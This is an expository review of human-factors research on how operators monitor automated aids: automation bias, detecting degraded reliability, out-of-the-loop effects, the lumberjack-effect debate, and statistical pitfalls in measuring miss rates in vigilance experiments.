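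Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated aid instead of weighing all the evidence. In Bahner's studies, most people who did this had never looked at the contrary evidence, although the name suggests that they saw it and sided with the machine. Their mistake resembled neglecting an automated gauge, which is why Parasuraman and Manzey's review treats complacency and automation bias as overlapping.

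Manzey and colleagues concluded from their own experiments that people could follow a wrong diagnosis even without skipping checks. Some saw readings that contradicted the diagnosis and discounted them. Others opened the right readings but apparently did not take them in, much as Bainbridge's operators could copy numbers into a log without noticing what they meant. Researchers who only counted clicks would record these people as having checked fully.

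These studies come closest to meeting Moray and Inagaki's standard, because they compare what people checked with what a complete check required. Even so, a complete check is not always the best choice. Suppose it takes ten seconds. A repair takes 60 seconds, during which the operator controls the affected system by hand, so a wrong repair order wastes about a minute. If time is all that matters, checking is worthwhile only when more than one diagnosis in six is wrong, and someone who has seen the aid give many correct diagnoses could sensibly skip the check. But if a wrong diagnosis could leave a crew without oxygen, a ten-second check is well worth doing. No real crew was at risk in the simulation, so the students' behaviour may not show what they would do in a real control room.

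Manzey and colleagues also tracked how checking changed with experience. A failure of the aid affected people more than a run of correct diagnoses did. That is reasonable, since one wrong diagnosis proves that the aid can be wrong, while another correct one adds little to a long series. People who work with very reliable automation therefore rarely get the experience that would make them check it.

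A second automated aid can affect whether people detect the failures of the first. *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure* (2025) reports an experiment in simulated air traffic control, where people could have a simpler aid alongside one that did more of the work. The results suggest that the simpler aid could help people when only the other aid fails, but make things worse when both fail. People may therefore fail to check the simpler aid too.

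### Noticing that a machine has got worse

Automation can also become less accurate without breaking down. An inspection system that used to be right 90% of the time may drop to 85% after a change in the lighting or the product. No single error reveals the drop, so the supervisor has to notice that errors have become more common.

In *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids*, Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured how far an aid's reliability must fall before people report the decline. Sixty people worked with an aid that inspected smartphone screens for scratches. They first saw it work, usually for 60 screens, at a reliability of 75% or 90%. Over the next 100 screens, its reliability stayed the same or was 5 or 10 percentage points lower. People verified each of the aid's judgments and pressed a "Failure" button as soon as they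 believed it had become less reliable. Each person did this in 12 different scenarios.

They needed a long time to be sure. The researchers' statistical model gives the chance that a typical person had pressed the button by a given point. After 20 screens it was only about 14% for a ten-point decline, whichever reliability the aid had started with. After all 100 screens it was as follows:

| Decline in reliability | Aid that started at 75% | Aid that started at 90% |
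|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 9% |
| 5 points | 68% | 55% |
| 10 points | 91% | 94% |

The researchers define a threshold as the decline at which half of such reports would have come in. After 100 screens, this threshold was 2.5 points for the aid that started at 75% and 4.6 points for the one that started at 90%. So people who had seen a better aid needed a larger decline before they called it faulty. Tan and colleagues suggest that a good record makes people dismiss early errors as chance.

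The top row of the table suggests a less blameworthy explanation for this than complacency. With the weaker aid, people reported a decline 31% of the time when there was none. Their threshold was low partly because they raised so many false alarms. With the better aid, they raised fewer false alarms and missed more of the five-point declines, as someone with a stricter criterion would. They were also better at telling a real decline from none. If the five-point row gives the hits and the top row the false alarms, d′ is about 1.5 for the better aid and 1.0 for the weaker one.

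People with the more reliable aid had an easier task in one respect. When an aid's reliability falls from 90% to 85%, its expected errors in 100 screens rise by half, from 10 to 15. When reliability falls from 75% to 70%, expected errors rise by only a fifth, from 25 to 30, which is harder to notice. The weaker aid's error count would also vary more by chance. A supervisor of very reliable automation might therefore notice a decline sooner than these thresholds suggest, provided that they see the errors.

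The participants saw the aid's failures because they had to verify every screen and knew that the aid might get worse. Someone who checks one output in ten would need about ten times as many outputs to collect the same evidence as someone who checks them all. People who check less because the automation has worked well therefore take longer to discover that it no longer does.

People don't always stop relying on automation when they notice it fail. Gawron describes experiments by Victor Riley in which people could hand a simple sorting task to an automated system. Students did not use the system less after it failed. When Riley repeated the work with pilots, a third of them kept using it the whole time it was failing.

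## What does an operator lose by being out of the loop?

A complacent operator misses a failure by not looking, but even one who looks can be slow to notice the failure, understand it or take back control if the machine has been doing all the work. In *Is Something Wrong?*, a review of research on failure detection, Gawron (2019) traces the division into these steps to a 1976 paper by Curry and Gai.

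An operator can notice a failure but misidentify it or respond wrongly. In a 1968 simulator study by Vreuls and colleagues, pilots flew final approaches on an autopilot that sometimes failed. Some noticed a failure but blamed the wrong axis of flight, and some switched off the autopilot on the wrong axis.

### Noticing the failure

Researchers test whether taking part helps people notice a failure by comparing people who control a system with people who watch a machine control it. Kessel and Wickens did this with 18 male students at the University of Illinois in the late 1970s, in *The Internal Model*. A target moved along a curving path on a small screen, and some students used a joystick to make a cursor follow it, while others watched a simulated autopilot steer the cursor. Normally the position of the stick mainly set the cursor's speed. Four to six times in each 150-second trial, the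 system changed so that the stick mainly set the cursor's acceleration, which made it much harder to steer. Students pressed a trigger when they noticed the change. If they hadn't responded after six seconds, the system went back to normal.

The students who controlled the cursor noticed the changes faster and more accurately than those who watched. They kept this advantage when everyone also did a second tracking task with the left hand, although the second task hurt their performance more than the watchers'.

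Kessel and Wickens had several reasons to expect this. A person holding the stick can feel through the hand that the system has started to respond differently, and can test a suspicion by moving the stick. Controlling a system may also give people a more exact internal model of how it will respond. But watching is less work, and it makes a failure easier to see. People at the controls begin to compensate for a change before they are aware of it, which makes the error on the screen smaller.

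The six-day experiment was designed to separate the internal model from the feel of the stick. One group controlled for three days and then watched for three, another did the reverse, and a third watched throughout. The students who switched from controlling to watching no longer had the feel of the stick, but they still noticed changes better than students who were watching for the first time. Extra practice doesn't seem to explain this, because the group that watched throughout did not improve in its second three days. Controlling had apparently taught people something about the system that they could still use when they were only watching.

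Watching first did little to help people who later took the controls. They may have had a small advantage on the first day of testing, but it was gone by the second. Kessel and Wickens (1982), in *The Transfer of Failure-Detection Skills between Monitoring and Controlling Dynamic Systems*, reported the same one-way transfer. If this holds outside the laboratory, operators who learned the job by hand will be better monitors than a later generation who have only watched the machine.

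The evidence for the feel of the controls is mixed. In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, each student both controlled and watched, and the advantage of controlling was only about a fifth as large. Kessel and Wickens suggested that these students had learned visual cues while watching and kept relying on them when they had the stick, neglecting better information from the hand. But when they compared a stick that resisted movement with one that didn't, people detected failures just as well with the free-moving stick, according to Gawron. The free-moving stick removed only part of the feel, though, since people could still sense where their hand was.

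These students faced about two changes a minute and knew more were coming. They had no time to get bored and little reason to trust the autopilot. So being out of the loop can make failures harder to notice even without complacency, mind wandering or rare signals. The experiment can't show how large the loss would be for someone who has gone months without a failure.

Ephrath and Curry (1977), in *Detection by pilots of system failures during instrument landings*, found the opposite. Fifteen professional pilots landed a simulated aircraft with no outside visibility, in different levels of wind. The autopilot controlled both the lateral and longitudinal axes, one of them, or neither. Pilots detected failures significantly faster in an axis the autopilot was flying than in one they were flying by hand. Gawron adds that they missed failures only in axes under manual control.

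To reconcile the two sets of results, William Rouse proposed in 1981 that controlling helps if it provides cues that point directly to the failure and leaves the person enough spare attention to use them. Otherwise, it only adds work. The student with a joystick had one simple task, and the change directly affected what the hand was doing. A pilot landing blind in gusty wind has far more to attend to, and Ephrath and Curry found that workload was highest when pilots flew by hand.

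Workload is probably only part of the explanation, though. Ephrath and Curry separated the effects of workload and the pilot's role, and found that the role mattered more. Kessel and Wickens's point about compensation may explain the rest. A pilot flying by hand in gusts is constantly correcting small errors, and can correct for the first effects of a failure while mistaking them for the wind. With an autopilot that normally holds its course, a pilot can recognise a failure when the aircraft starts to wander.

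Some failures are also much easier to see than others, whoever is flying. In the study by Vreuls and colleagues, pilots missed 39 of 216 failures in which the autopilot stopped controlling the aircraft, but only 5 of 216 in which it steered the aircraft away at a quarter of a degree per second. Without a warning light, they took an average of 15.7 seconds to detect that the autopilot had stopped and 7.2 seconds to detect that it was steering away. An autopilot that stops working leaves the aircraft roughly where it was, so at first there is almost nothing to notice.

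### Understanding it

An operator may see every reading on the panel without understanding what the readings mean together. Situation awareness includes both seeing and understanding them, as well as knowing what will happen next. Researchers often measure it by freezing a simulation without warning, blanking the screens and asking questions about the current state of the system.

Mica Endsley, who developed that method, used the idea in a 1995 experiment with Esin Kiris. People made decisions about a car journey with help from an expert system, a program that applies stored rules to recommend a choice. There were five levels of automation. At the first, the person did everything. At the second, the program made suggestions. At the third, it acted if the person agreed, and at the fourth, it acted unless the person objected. At the fifth, it acted alone. Then the program failed, and people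 had to decide for themselves.

People who had worked with the fully automated program took longer to decide after it failed than people who had worked manually. They knew the basic facts about as well as the manual group, but had lower situation awareness because they understood less of what those facts meant for the journey. Partial automation did less harm than full automation.

A later meta-analysis put these results on a scale from −1 to 1, where −1 means that every step up in automation made things worse. Endsley and Kiris's experiment scored −0.84 both for performance after the failure and for situation awareness, and 0 for workload, so overload doesn't seem to have caused the loss. Endsley and Kiris attributed the loss to the change from active to passive processing. People who have to choose a route themselves must combine the facts into a picture of the situation, but they can skip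 that step when they watch a program choose.

Gawron describes an experiment by Kerstholt and Passenier (2000) that supports this explanation. Thirty maritime students used one of two aids to deal with faults in a simulated ship's systems. One aid made the students enter readings from the affected systems before it advised them, and the other did the whole diagnosis itself. Students with the fully automatic aid took more wrong actions. When the researchers removed both aids, the students who had been entering readings approached problems in a more structured way. Both aids gave the same advice, so the difference must come from what the students had to do to get it.

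### Taking back control

An operator who knows what is wrong may still be unable to fix it quickly. Besides the loss of skill that Bainbridge described, the automation itself can make the takeover harder. After an engine fails, for example, an autopilot can hold the wings level by applying more and more correction. When the pilot disconnects it, the correction disappears, and the aircraft may begin to roll just as the pilot takes the controls.

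Simulator studies show how long pilots can take to respond to a malfunction. Gawron summarises one from 1996 in which Dennis Beringer gave 29 pilots, all with at least 300 hours of flying, four kinds of autopilot and trim malfunction. They took 12 to 54 seconds to respond when the autopilot rolled the aircraft at six degrees a second, and 21 to 85 seconds when it changed the pitch at a fifth of a degree a second. Some pilots disconnected the autopilot at once, while others left it on and tried to overpower it. In a follow-up with 24 pilots, everyone responded within five seconds to a fast runaway roll, but the slowest took more than four minutes to respond to an attitude indicator that was slowly drifting.

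These times include noticing and understanding as well as taking over. All the pilots were using the autopilot, so the times don't show how much faster the same pilots would have been flying by hand. To measure what an operator loses through automation, a researcher needs to compare people who had more of it with people who had less.

### More automation and less

Automation is usually partial. In 2000 Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens divided the work a machine can take over into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The machine can do more or less of the work at each stage. A hospital system, for example, might flag abnormal symptoms, combine them into a diagnosis, recommend a treatment, or deliver the drug through a pump.

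The degree of automation is higher if the machine does more at the same stage or also takes on a later stage. This definition ranks some machines, but it doesn't provide a measurement for comparing any two. For example, nobody can say whether a machine that does all of the analysis and none of the choosing is more or less automated than one that does a little of each.

In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Wickens, Huiyang Li and Dietrich Manzey published a meta-analysis of 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. They tested whether more automation helps while the automation works but does more harm when it fails. Wickens calls this the lumberjack effect, after the saying that the higher a tree is, the harder it falls.

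Few of the original papers reported the size of their effects, so Onnasch and colleagues used ranks. Within each experiment, they ranked the conditions by degree of automation and again by results, treating two conditions as tied if the difference between them was not statistically significant. They then calculated Kendall's τ, which compares the two rankings pair by pair:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / √[all pairs × (all pairs − pairs with tied results)]

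Suppose an experiment compares three degrees of automation, and people do significantly better with the highest than with the other two, which don't differ. Of the three possible pairs, two are in the same order and one is tied, so τ is 2/√(3 × 2), or 0.82. It would be 0.82 whether the advantage was small or huge. Averaged over the experiments, the results were:

| Outcome | Experiments with data | Average τ |
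|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | 0.51 |
| Performance after it breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Reported workload | 12 | −0.24 |

All four averages are in the predicted direction, but the evidence is stronger for some than for others. The benefit of working automation is clear. The evidence for worse performance after a breakdown comes from half as many experiments, of which five showed the predicted harm, three showed essentially no effect and one showed an improvement. Onnasch and colleagues used one-sided tests, which look for an effect only in the expected direction, and obtained p-values of 0.03 for performance after a breakdown and 0.05 for situation awareness. Two-sided tests would give about 0.06 and 0.10. However, counting every non-significant difference as a tie may have hidden real effects in small experiments.

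The average result for situation awareness also can't show that losing awareness makes people miss failures, because it partly measures the misses themselves. Some of the experiments asked people what they knew. In others, the researchers inferred poor awareness from missed failures, such as overlooking an event that the automation had failed to report or following its wrong advice.

### The step from analysis to action

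Onnasch and colleagues also proposed that automation becomes especially risky when it goes from analysing information to choosing an action. In the six experiments that compared automation on either side of that boundary, the average τ was 0.68 for performance with working automation and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown, compared with 0.51 and −0.34 overall.

The idea is plausible for the same reason as Endsley and Kiris's explanation. An operator who gets a diagnosis from a machine but has to decide what to do about it must still think about the state of the system. Memory research is consistent with this, since people remember material better when they produce it themselves than when they only read it. If the boundary is real, designers should leave the operator some part in choosing the action where recovery matters, which is a more specific rule than "prefer medium levels of automation".

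However, only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown. The average of −0.90 comes from their scores, −0.82 and −1, and both were by Manzey's group in Berlin. The result is a good reason to test the boundary, but two experiments from one laboratory are not enough to establish it.

### Nuclear control rooms

Most participants in the 18 experiments were students who had learned a task in a few hours. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (2018), Jamieson and Skraaning objected that the results might not apply to complex work. They picked out the four experiments that used other participants. One, with airline pilots in a full simulator, found that performance improved with the degree of automation while the automation worked. Two found no such effect, and one, with military personnel working outside their speciality, found that performance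 got worse. Only one of the four, Metzger and Parasuraman's study of air traffic controllers, measured performance after a failure, and its τ was 0.

Jamieson and Skraaning also doubted that complex automation comes in degrees. They cited a working group for the FAA that found several airlines had written policies around fixed levels of automation and later dropped them. Pilots switch the autopilot, the automatic throttle and the flight-management computer on and off in different combinations, and these combinations don't form a single scale.

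Jamieson and Skraaning then tested the lumberjack effect themselves in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020). Licensed crews operated a full simulation of a nuclear power plant, and a computerised system helped them carry out written procedures at four degrees of automation, starting with fully manual work. In each scenario, a crew tested the valves that relieve pressure in the plant, and one stuck open. The crew was supposed to close a second valve to block the leak, and to do so again when later disturbances brought the stuck valve back into use.

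Situation awareness increased with the degree of automation, the opposite of what the lumberjack model predicts. Workload did not change reliably, and neither did the crews' handling of the fault. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the model was of little use to designers of complex systems.

Wickens, who had run the tracking experiments with Kessel, and Onnasch and two other colleagues argue in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that the experiment did not test the lumberjack effect. The valve failed, but the system that helped the crews with their procedures kept working. A working aid for managing faults might well make people better at managing them. A test of the lumberjack effect would have required the aid to stop working or give wrong instructions.

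Skraaning and Jamieson argue in *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024) that researchers define automation failure too narrowly when they count only a sudden loss of the automation's own function. In the Boeing 737 MAX accidents, a faulty sensor sent wrong data to flight-control software, which then worked as programmed. In the nuclear experiment, the stuck valve kept the procedure system from moving to its next step, so the crews lost its help even though nothing inside it had broken.

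Fifteen commentaries followed. Endsley, who otherwise sided with Wickens, agreed that the stuck valve was a fair example of the failures operators meet. But it tested something different from most studies in the meta-analysis, which measured how well people did the whole task by hand after the automation broke down. Crews could be good at dealing with a fault their aid can't handle but bad at working without the aid. The nuclear result therefore limits how widely the lumberjack effect applies, but doesn't contradict the earlier finding about breakdowns.

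The two sides also disagree about what the crews knew. After each scenario, operators rated how important various plant readings had been, and the researchers compared these with experts' ratings. Wickens and colleagues pointed out that an operator can know that the position of a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. Endsley added that by the end of a scenario, operators may have worked out what they hadn't understood when the fault occurred. Skraaning and Jamieson answered that no measure of situation awareness is well validated for this kind of work, and that interrupting a crew to ask questions would disturb the task. Those are good reasons for choosing the measure, but a rating of importance still isn't evidence that operators knew the state of the plant.

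Other research on complex work has produced mixed findings on the same question. Tao compared paper, electronic and computer-based versions of a nuclear plant's emergency procedures. With the most automated version, operators performed well and had less mental work, but their situation awareness was lower. In *Impact of Automation*, Balfe studied another complex control task and found that workload fell as automation increased, even during disruptions, and that performance was most consistent at the highest level of automation.

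The crews' opinions fit the lumberjack effect: they reported more out-of-the-loop problems as the degree of automation rose, and the trend was statistically reliable. Wickens and colleagues think Jamieson and Skraaning gave these reports too little weight. Skraaning and Jamieson reply that operators may simply have disliked an unfamiliar system, and that experiments would be unnecessary if opinions were enough. The ratings do show that experienced operators expected trouble from the more automated versions, but the performance data should have settled whether they would have had it.

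The experiment did not measure how well crews performed when nothing was wrong, so half of the predicted trade-off went untested.

These objections reflect a disagreement about what the lumberjack effect claims. Skraaning and Jamieson treat it as a universal prediction, so one careful experiment without the effect counts heavily against it. Endsley takes it to mean that more automation makes out-of-the-loop problems more likely, by an amount that depends on the task, the display, the training and any competing work. Endsley cites a list of 26 aircraft accidents and incidents involving automation, and attributes 58% of them to operators who were out of the loop or had lost situation awareness. The list shows that the problem occurs among professionals, but not that more automation makes it more common, because it leaves out flights on which the crew coped with a failure. If the effect depends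 on so many conditions, a designer can't use it to predict what will happen in a particular control room without knowing which of them apply there.

Finally, the experiment may have been too small to find a loss. Eight crews worked at each degree of automation. With eight crews, a simple comparison of two degrees has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if its average is about 1.15 times its standard deviation across crews, which is a very large effect. Skraaning and Jamieson responded by adding data from two more scenarios in the same series of experiments. The effects on response time and task performance were still far from significant (p = 0.78 and 0.70), and they put the power of this larger analysis at 94%. That makes a large loss in handling this kind of fault unlikely. But power is calculated for an effect of an assumed size, and a smaller loss could still matter in a plant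 where a crew may face such a fault only once.

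## Can miss rates from few signals and short sessions be trusted?

A crew that meets a fault once in its career gives researchers one observation, which is too few to estimate a miss rate. Researchers therefore make signals far more common in experiments than they are at work. But people watch differently when signals are common, so miss rates in experiments may differ from those at work.

Craig, who proposed the probability-matching theory, estimated that in many monitoring jobs a critical signal comes about once every two weeks, or once in 80 hours of watching for someone who watches 40 hours a week. In Parasuraman's main experiment with automated gauges, the software failed 6 to 21 times in each half-hour session, roughly 1,000 to 3,400 times as often. Grier et al. report that signals make up 2% to 5% of events in typical laboratory studies and may be rarer in real settings. *Autopilot,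 Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* mentions systems that fail once in 10 million hours of use. An operator who watched such a system for 2,000 hours a year would wait 5,000 years, on average, to see it fail.

Robert Mackie, who edited the proceedings of a 1976 symposium on vigilance, criticised laboratory research for using signal rates far above those in real monitoring jobs. He was right about the rates, but a short experiment can't use realistic ones. At one signal in 80 hours, only one half-hour session in 160 would contain a signal, and a researcher who wanted 24 observations would need about 3,840 sessions. Teichner found that even some laboratory studies had so few signals that the experimenters had to average over long periods to get a percentage.

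Fitting more signals into an hour can raise or lower the miss rate, depending on how it is done. Making a larger share of the events signals usually raises detection, through the prevalence effect, while speeding up all the events usually lowers it. Loeb and Binford, in *Variation in performance on auditory and visual monitoring tasks*, tried both with 112 students, who watched a moving spot of light for double jumps and listened for slightly louder bursts in a series of noise bursts. The event rate affected detection more than the signal rate did. For the sounds, detection was lower at the faster event rate in two of three comparisons where prevalence was the same.

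Small increases in the signal rate may not matter much. *Vigilance Performance as a Function of Task and Environmental Variables* (Bergum and Lehr, 1963) reports 14 experiments on about 600 inexperienced National Guard trainees in Texas. Most of the trainees watched a ring of 20 lamps that flashed in turn, four a second, and pressed a button when a lamp failed to light. In one experiment, 80 trainees worked at both 6 and 24 signals an hour, half of them with the lamps and half with a meter. The higher rate improved detection on the lamps but not on the meter. Bergum and Lehr considered signal rate a minor influence overall. But even their lower rate was 480 times the rate in Craig's estimate, so their results provide little evidence about the rates in between.

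Some researchers get more data by having people respond to everything except the rare signal. In the Sustained Attention to Response Task, people see a stream of digits and press a key for every digit except one. This produces a response every second or so, but *Beyond detection rate* cites critics who argue that the task mainly tests whether people can hold back a habitual keypress. When researchers changed tasks of this kind so that people seldom had to respond, they no longer produced a robust vigilance decrement.

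The same problem affects false alarms, which researchers need for calculating sensitivity. In 1970 John Swets and Alfred Kristofferson advised experimenters to use weaker signals, so that d′ would be between 1 and 2 and the false-alarm rate above about 2%. Teichner objected that this changes the original question, which was why people on watch miss signals they would normally report almost without error. When the psychologist Don Norman suggested modifying vigilance experiments to induce false alarms, Harry Jerison similarly replied that this might remove whatever made the task a good test of sustained attention. *The vigilance decrement* accepts that every experiment gives up some control or some realism, and recommends using many different designs so that they don't all give up the same thing.

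### How precise is a miss rate?

In Molloy and Parasuraman's experiment with one failure per session, people who did all three flight tasks detected the failure in 14 of 24 sessions, or 58%. The 95% interval, roughly the range of true detection rates that could easily have produced this result, is 39% to 76%. The miss rate could therefore be anywhere from about 24% to 61%.

Even that range is too narrow, because it treats the 24 sessions as independent, when in fact 12 people did two sessions each. Someone who misses one failure is probably more likely than average to miss another. If the results of a person's two sessions have a correlation of r, the 24 sessions carry about as much information as

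24/(1 + r)

independent ones. At the extreme, where everyone does the same thing both times, there are really only 12 observations, and the interval widens to between 32% and 81%.

Comparisons between groups are fragile for the same reason. The people who watched only the gauges detected the failure in 21 of 24 sessions, compared with 14 of 24 for the people with three tasks. If all the sessions were independent, Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, would give a p-value of 0.049 for this difference. One more detection by the people with three tasks would have raised it to 0.09. The difference is plausible, and other experiments with the same gauges support it, but this experiment could not establish it alone.

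An unbroken record of detections is also weaker evidence than it looks. If an operator's true miss rate is m, the chance of detecting n independent signals in a row is (1 − m)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 5%, n has to be large enough that an operator with a 5% miss rate would have less than a 5% chance of a perfect record:

0.95ⁿ < 0.05, so n > ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 ≈ 58.4

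Showing with 95% confidence that an operator misses fewer than 5% of signals takes 59 signals without a miss. At one signal every two weeks, that is more than two years. If the operator misses one, it takes 93 signals and more than three and a half years. Showing a miss rate below 1% takes 299 detections in a row, or eleven and a half years.

Thirty operators together would see 59 signals in about four weeks, but their combined results would give only an average miss rate. If 29 of them never missed a signal and one missed half, the average would be under 2%. The operator who missed half would see about two signals in that time and would have a one-in-four chance of detecting both.

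### Sensitivity from a handful of signals

Few signals also distort sensitivity, because d′ is undefined for a person who detects every signal or gives no false alarms. Researchers usually deal with this by adding 0.5 to each count and 1 to each total before they calculate the rates. The documentation of sdt-metrics, a software package for these calculations, gives the rule for hits as

corrected hit rate = (hits + 0.5) / (hits + misses + 1)

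A perfect observer who sees 4 signals then scores 4.5/5, or 90%. The same observer would score 40.5/41, or 98.8%, with 40 signals. False alarms work the same way. Suppose that non-signals outnumber signals by 50 to 1 and that the observer makes no errors of any kind:

| Signals | Non-signals | Corrected hit rate | Corrected false-alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 200 | 90% | 0.25% | 4.1 |
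| 40 | 2,000 | 98.8% | 0.025% | 5.7 |

The rows differ only in session length, yet sensitivity seems much lower in the short session. A researcher who compared a practice session of 40 signals with a test of 4 would find a large loss of sensitivity in someone who had made no mistakes. Comparing blocks with equal numbers of signals avoids that error, but researchers still can't tell a very good observer from a perfect one if the blocks are small. With just one signal in a session, the corrected hit rate is either 75% or 25%.

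An older rule replaces a rate of 100% with 1 − 1/(2N), where N is the number of signals, and leaves other rates unchanged. With 4 signals, it gives an observer who detects every signal a rate of 87.5%. Hautus (1995), in *Corrections for extreme proportions and their biasing effects on estimated values*, used simulated data to compare this rule with adding 0.5 to every count. Adding 0.5 gave less biased estimates of d′, though they were always too low, while estimates from the older rule could be too high or too low. Brown and White, in *The optimal correction for estimating extreme discriminability*, describe many of the other corrections as arbitrary.

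The choice of correction also affects the criterion. Loeb and Binford calculated d′ and β for the whole hour and for ten-minute blocks, some of which contained only five signals. They filled in extreme rates by interpolation rather than adding 0.5. Their d′ values were about the same for the blocks and the whole hour, but β was generally higher in the blocks. They suspected that the very strict criteria in many vigilance studies came partly from how researchers filled in missing errors.

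### What practice and earlier failures teach

Craig blamed poor training for people's early overestimates of how common signals are. Colquhoun and Baddeley had already reported in 1964 that the number of signals people detected depended heavily on how often they had learned to expect them during practice.

An observer with a d′ of 3 might practise with signals in half of the events and then be tested with signals in a tenth. If all errors are equally bad, that observer might miss 7% of signals at the start of the watch and 22% at the end, purely from learning that signals had become rarer. The early miss rate would underestimate misses on the job, and the decline in detection would look like fatigue.

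Bergum and Lehr found evidence against this. The 80 trainees who worked at both signal rates did one 45-minute watch at each, with a 50-minute break between them. Starting at 24 signals an hour did not significantly affect their later performance at 6, and starting at 6 did not significantly affect their later performance at 24. However, the signal was a missing lamp flash, and only one flash in 600 was missing at the higher rate and one in 2,400 at the lower, so no one could have learned to expect a signal every few events. The experiment is therefore a weak test of the effect of a practice session in which half the events are signals.

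Newcomers also have to learn what a signal looks like. Loeb and Binford suggested that people begin by reporting many non-signals, then realise their mistake and become more careful. They cited their own earlier finding that people who returned for another session gave fewer false alarms at the start than they had the first time, but detected as many signals. Results from a single session therefore combine this learning with any effect of the watch itself.

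People also learn from automation's failures. An operator at work usually meets a first failure after a long period without any. In an experiment with many failures, everyone soon knows that the machine can fail, and the average miss rate depends almost entirely on later failures. People using the better constant software in Parasuraman's experiment met 24 failures over four sessions. If they all missed the first failure and 30% of the later ones, their average miss rate would be 33%, only three percentage points above the rate for later failures alone.

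Parasuraman's participants never really had a first failure in this sense, since the software failed about once every five minutes from the start. Molloy and Parasuraman came closer to testing first failures, but each person did two sessions, so only half of the 24 failures could have been a participant's first. These experiments therefore provide little direct evidence that first failures are harder to detect. The best reason to expect it is that Manzey's group found people more likely to rely on an aid without checking it if they had never seen it fail.

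### When the session ends

On Teichner's average curve, half of the 10-point loss comes in the first 15 minutes. If that half builds up steadily, the decline between the first four minutes and the last four minutes of a 12-minute experiment would be about 2.7 points. Detecting a change that small might take thousands of signals, and a researcher with fewer could easily conclude that the task produced no decrement.

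Experimenters can avoid this problem by choosing a task that people get worse at quickly, such as the picture-timing task that *Beyond detection rate* recommends. But people may get worse at judging picture durations in three minutes for different reasons than a control-room operator gets worse at monitoring in an hour.

A session can also overstate people's detection rate if they know when it will end. Bergum and Lehr told 20 trainees how long their 135-minute watch would be and let them keep a watch or clock. Their detections rose by 18% between the fourth and the last of five periods. Another 20 trainees, who had no clock and didn't know the length, showed no such rise. Operators also know when their shifts end, so a final spurt is realistic, but it filled a fifth of the trainees' session, and a half-hour spurt would fill only 6% of an eight-hour shift.

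### How late is too late?

Loeb and Binford counted a response as a detection only if it came within 2.5 seconds of the signal. They counted every other response as a false alarm, so someone who noticed a signal but pressed the key three seconds after it appeared was scored with both a miss and a false alarm.

Suppose a person sees 30 signals and 330 non-signals in an hour, notices every signal and makes no real false alarms, but presses too late three times. Each late press is scored as a miss and a false alarm, giving 27 hits, 3 misses and 3 false alarms. With the usual correction, d′ is 3.5, but it would have been 5.1 if every response had been on time.

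People respond more slowly as a watch goes on, so a short response window can also make slowing look like a loss of detection. Suppose responses that take longer than 2.5 seconds count as misses, and someone's response times follow a bell curve with an average of 1.8 seconds and a standard deviation of 0.4. About 4% of the responses would be recorded as misses. If the average rose to 2.1 seconds, about 16% would be, even though the person still noticed every signal.

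When failures are complex, the miss rate can depend entirely on how late a response can come before it counts as a miss. In Beringer's simulator study, pilots took 12 to 54 seconds to respond to a roll, so a ten-second limit would have given a miss rate of 100% and a one-minute limit 0%.

A long window causes the opposite error, because it counts more lucky key presses as detections. Someone who presses the key at random, once every five minutes on average, has about a 3% chance of hitting a ten-second window and an 18% chance of hitting a one-minute window. It is best to report response times and set the window by how soon someone has to act to prevent harm, since a detection after that point is effectively a miss.

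### Volunteers who have little practice or little reason to care

Most of the doubts so far about signal rates and session lengths suggest that experiments understate misses, but the choice of participants probably leads experiments to overstate them. Teichner cites two studies, from 1962 and 1963, in which the share of missed signals fell considerably with practice.

More practice isn't a complete solution, because people get bored with the experiment. Teichner suspected, from often serving as a subject, that people are less motivated in each new session. In Teichner's 1962 study, each person did a separate test just before the watch so that the researchers could set the signal's brightness. Detection then fell much further during the watch than was usual for that task, perhaps because people were already tired of it.

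Bergum and Lehr tested motivation more directly. They told 20 trainees that a lieutenant colonel or a master sergeant would look in from time to time. The visitors saw each trainee about four times during the 135 minutes and pointed out any signals the trainee missed while they were there. These trainees detected significantly more signals than 20 others who had no visitors. The visits also gave them feedback, but in a separate experiment, feedback after every signal made no significant difference. The visits therefore probably worked mainly by giving the trainees a reason to try.

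Money was less effective. Another group earned 20 cents for each detection and lost 20 cents for each miss. They did better than an unpaid group for the first 20 minutes of an hour's watch, but no better after that. In a later session without pay, they did worse than people who had never been paid. An experimenter can't assume that a small payment makes a volunteer as careful as someone whose job or life depends on the result.

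The table compares each feature of an experiment with ordinary work by a trained operator. When an experiment has several of these features, nobody knows how much their effects cancel out.

| Feature | Likely effect on the measured miss rate | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Signals are common | Too low | Baddeley and Colquhoun found more detections at higher prevalence; Bergum and Lehr found little difference between 6 and 24 signals an hour |
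| Practice includes many signals | Too low at first, with a steeper rise later | Colquhoun and Baddeley's work on expectation; Bergum and Lehr found no carry-over |
| Average covers first and later failures | Probably too low | Indirect, from the checking of automated aids |
| Session ends early | Too low | Teichner's average curve |
| People know when the session ends | Too low near the end | Bergum and Lehr's 18% rise |
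| Response window is short | Too high | The 2.5-second limit in Loeb and Binford; Beringer's slow responses |
| Few signals, with 0.5 added to each count | Too high for people who detect most signals | Arithmetic, and Hautus's simulations of d′ |
| People have had little practice | Too high | Two studies that Teichner cites |
| People have little reason to try | Too high | Bergum and Lehr's supervised trainees |

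### Better designs

Researchers can give each person a single failure and test many people. Failures stay rare for everyone, and researchers can still measure the effect of time by placing the failure early for some people and late for others. If the miss rate is around 40%, they need about 92 people to estimate it to within 10 percentage points, and about 370 to estimate it to within 5. They need nearly 100 people in each group to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a miss rate of 40% from one of 60%.

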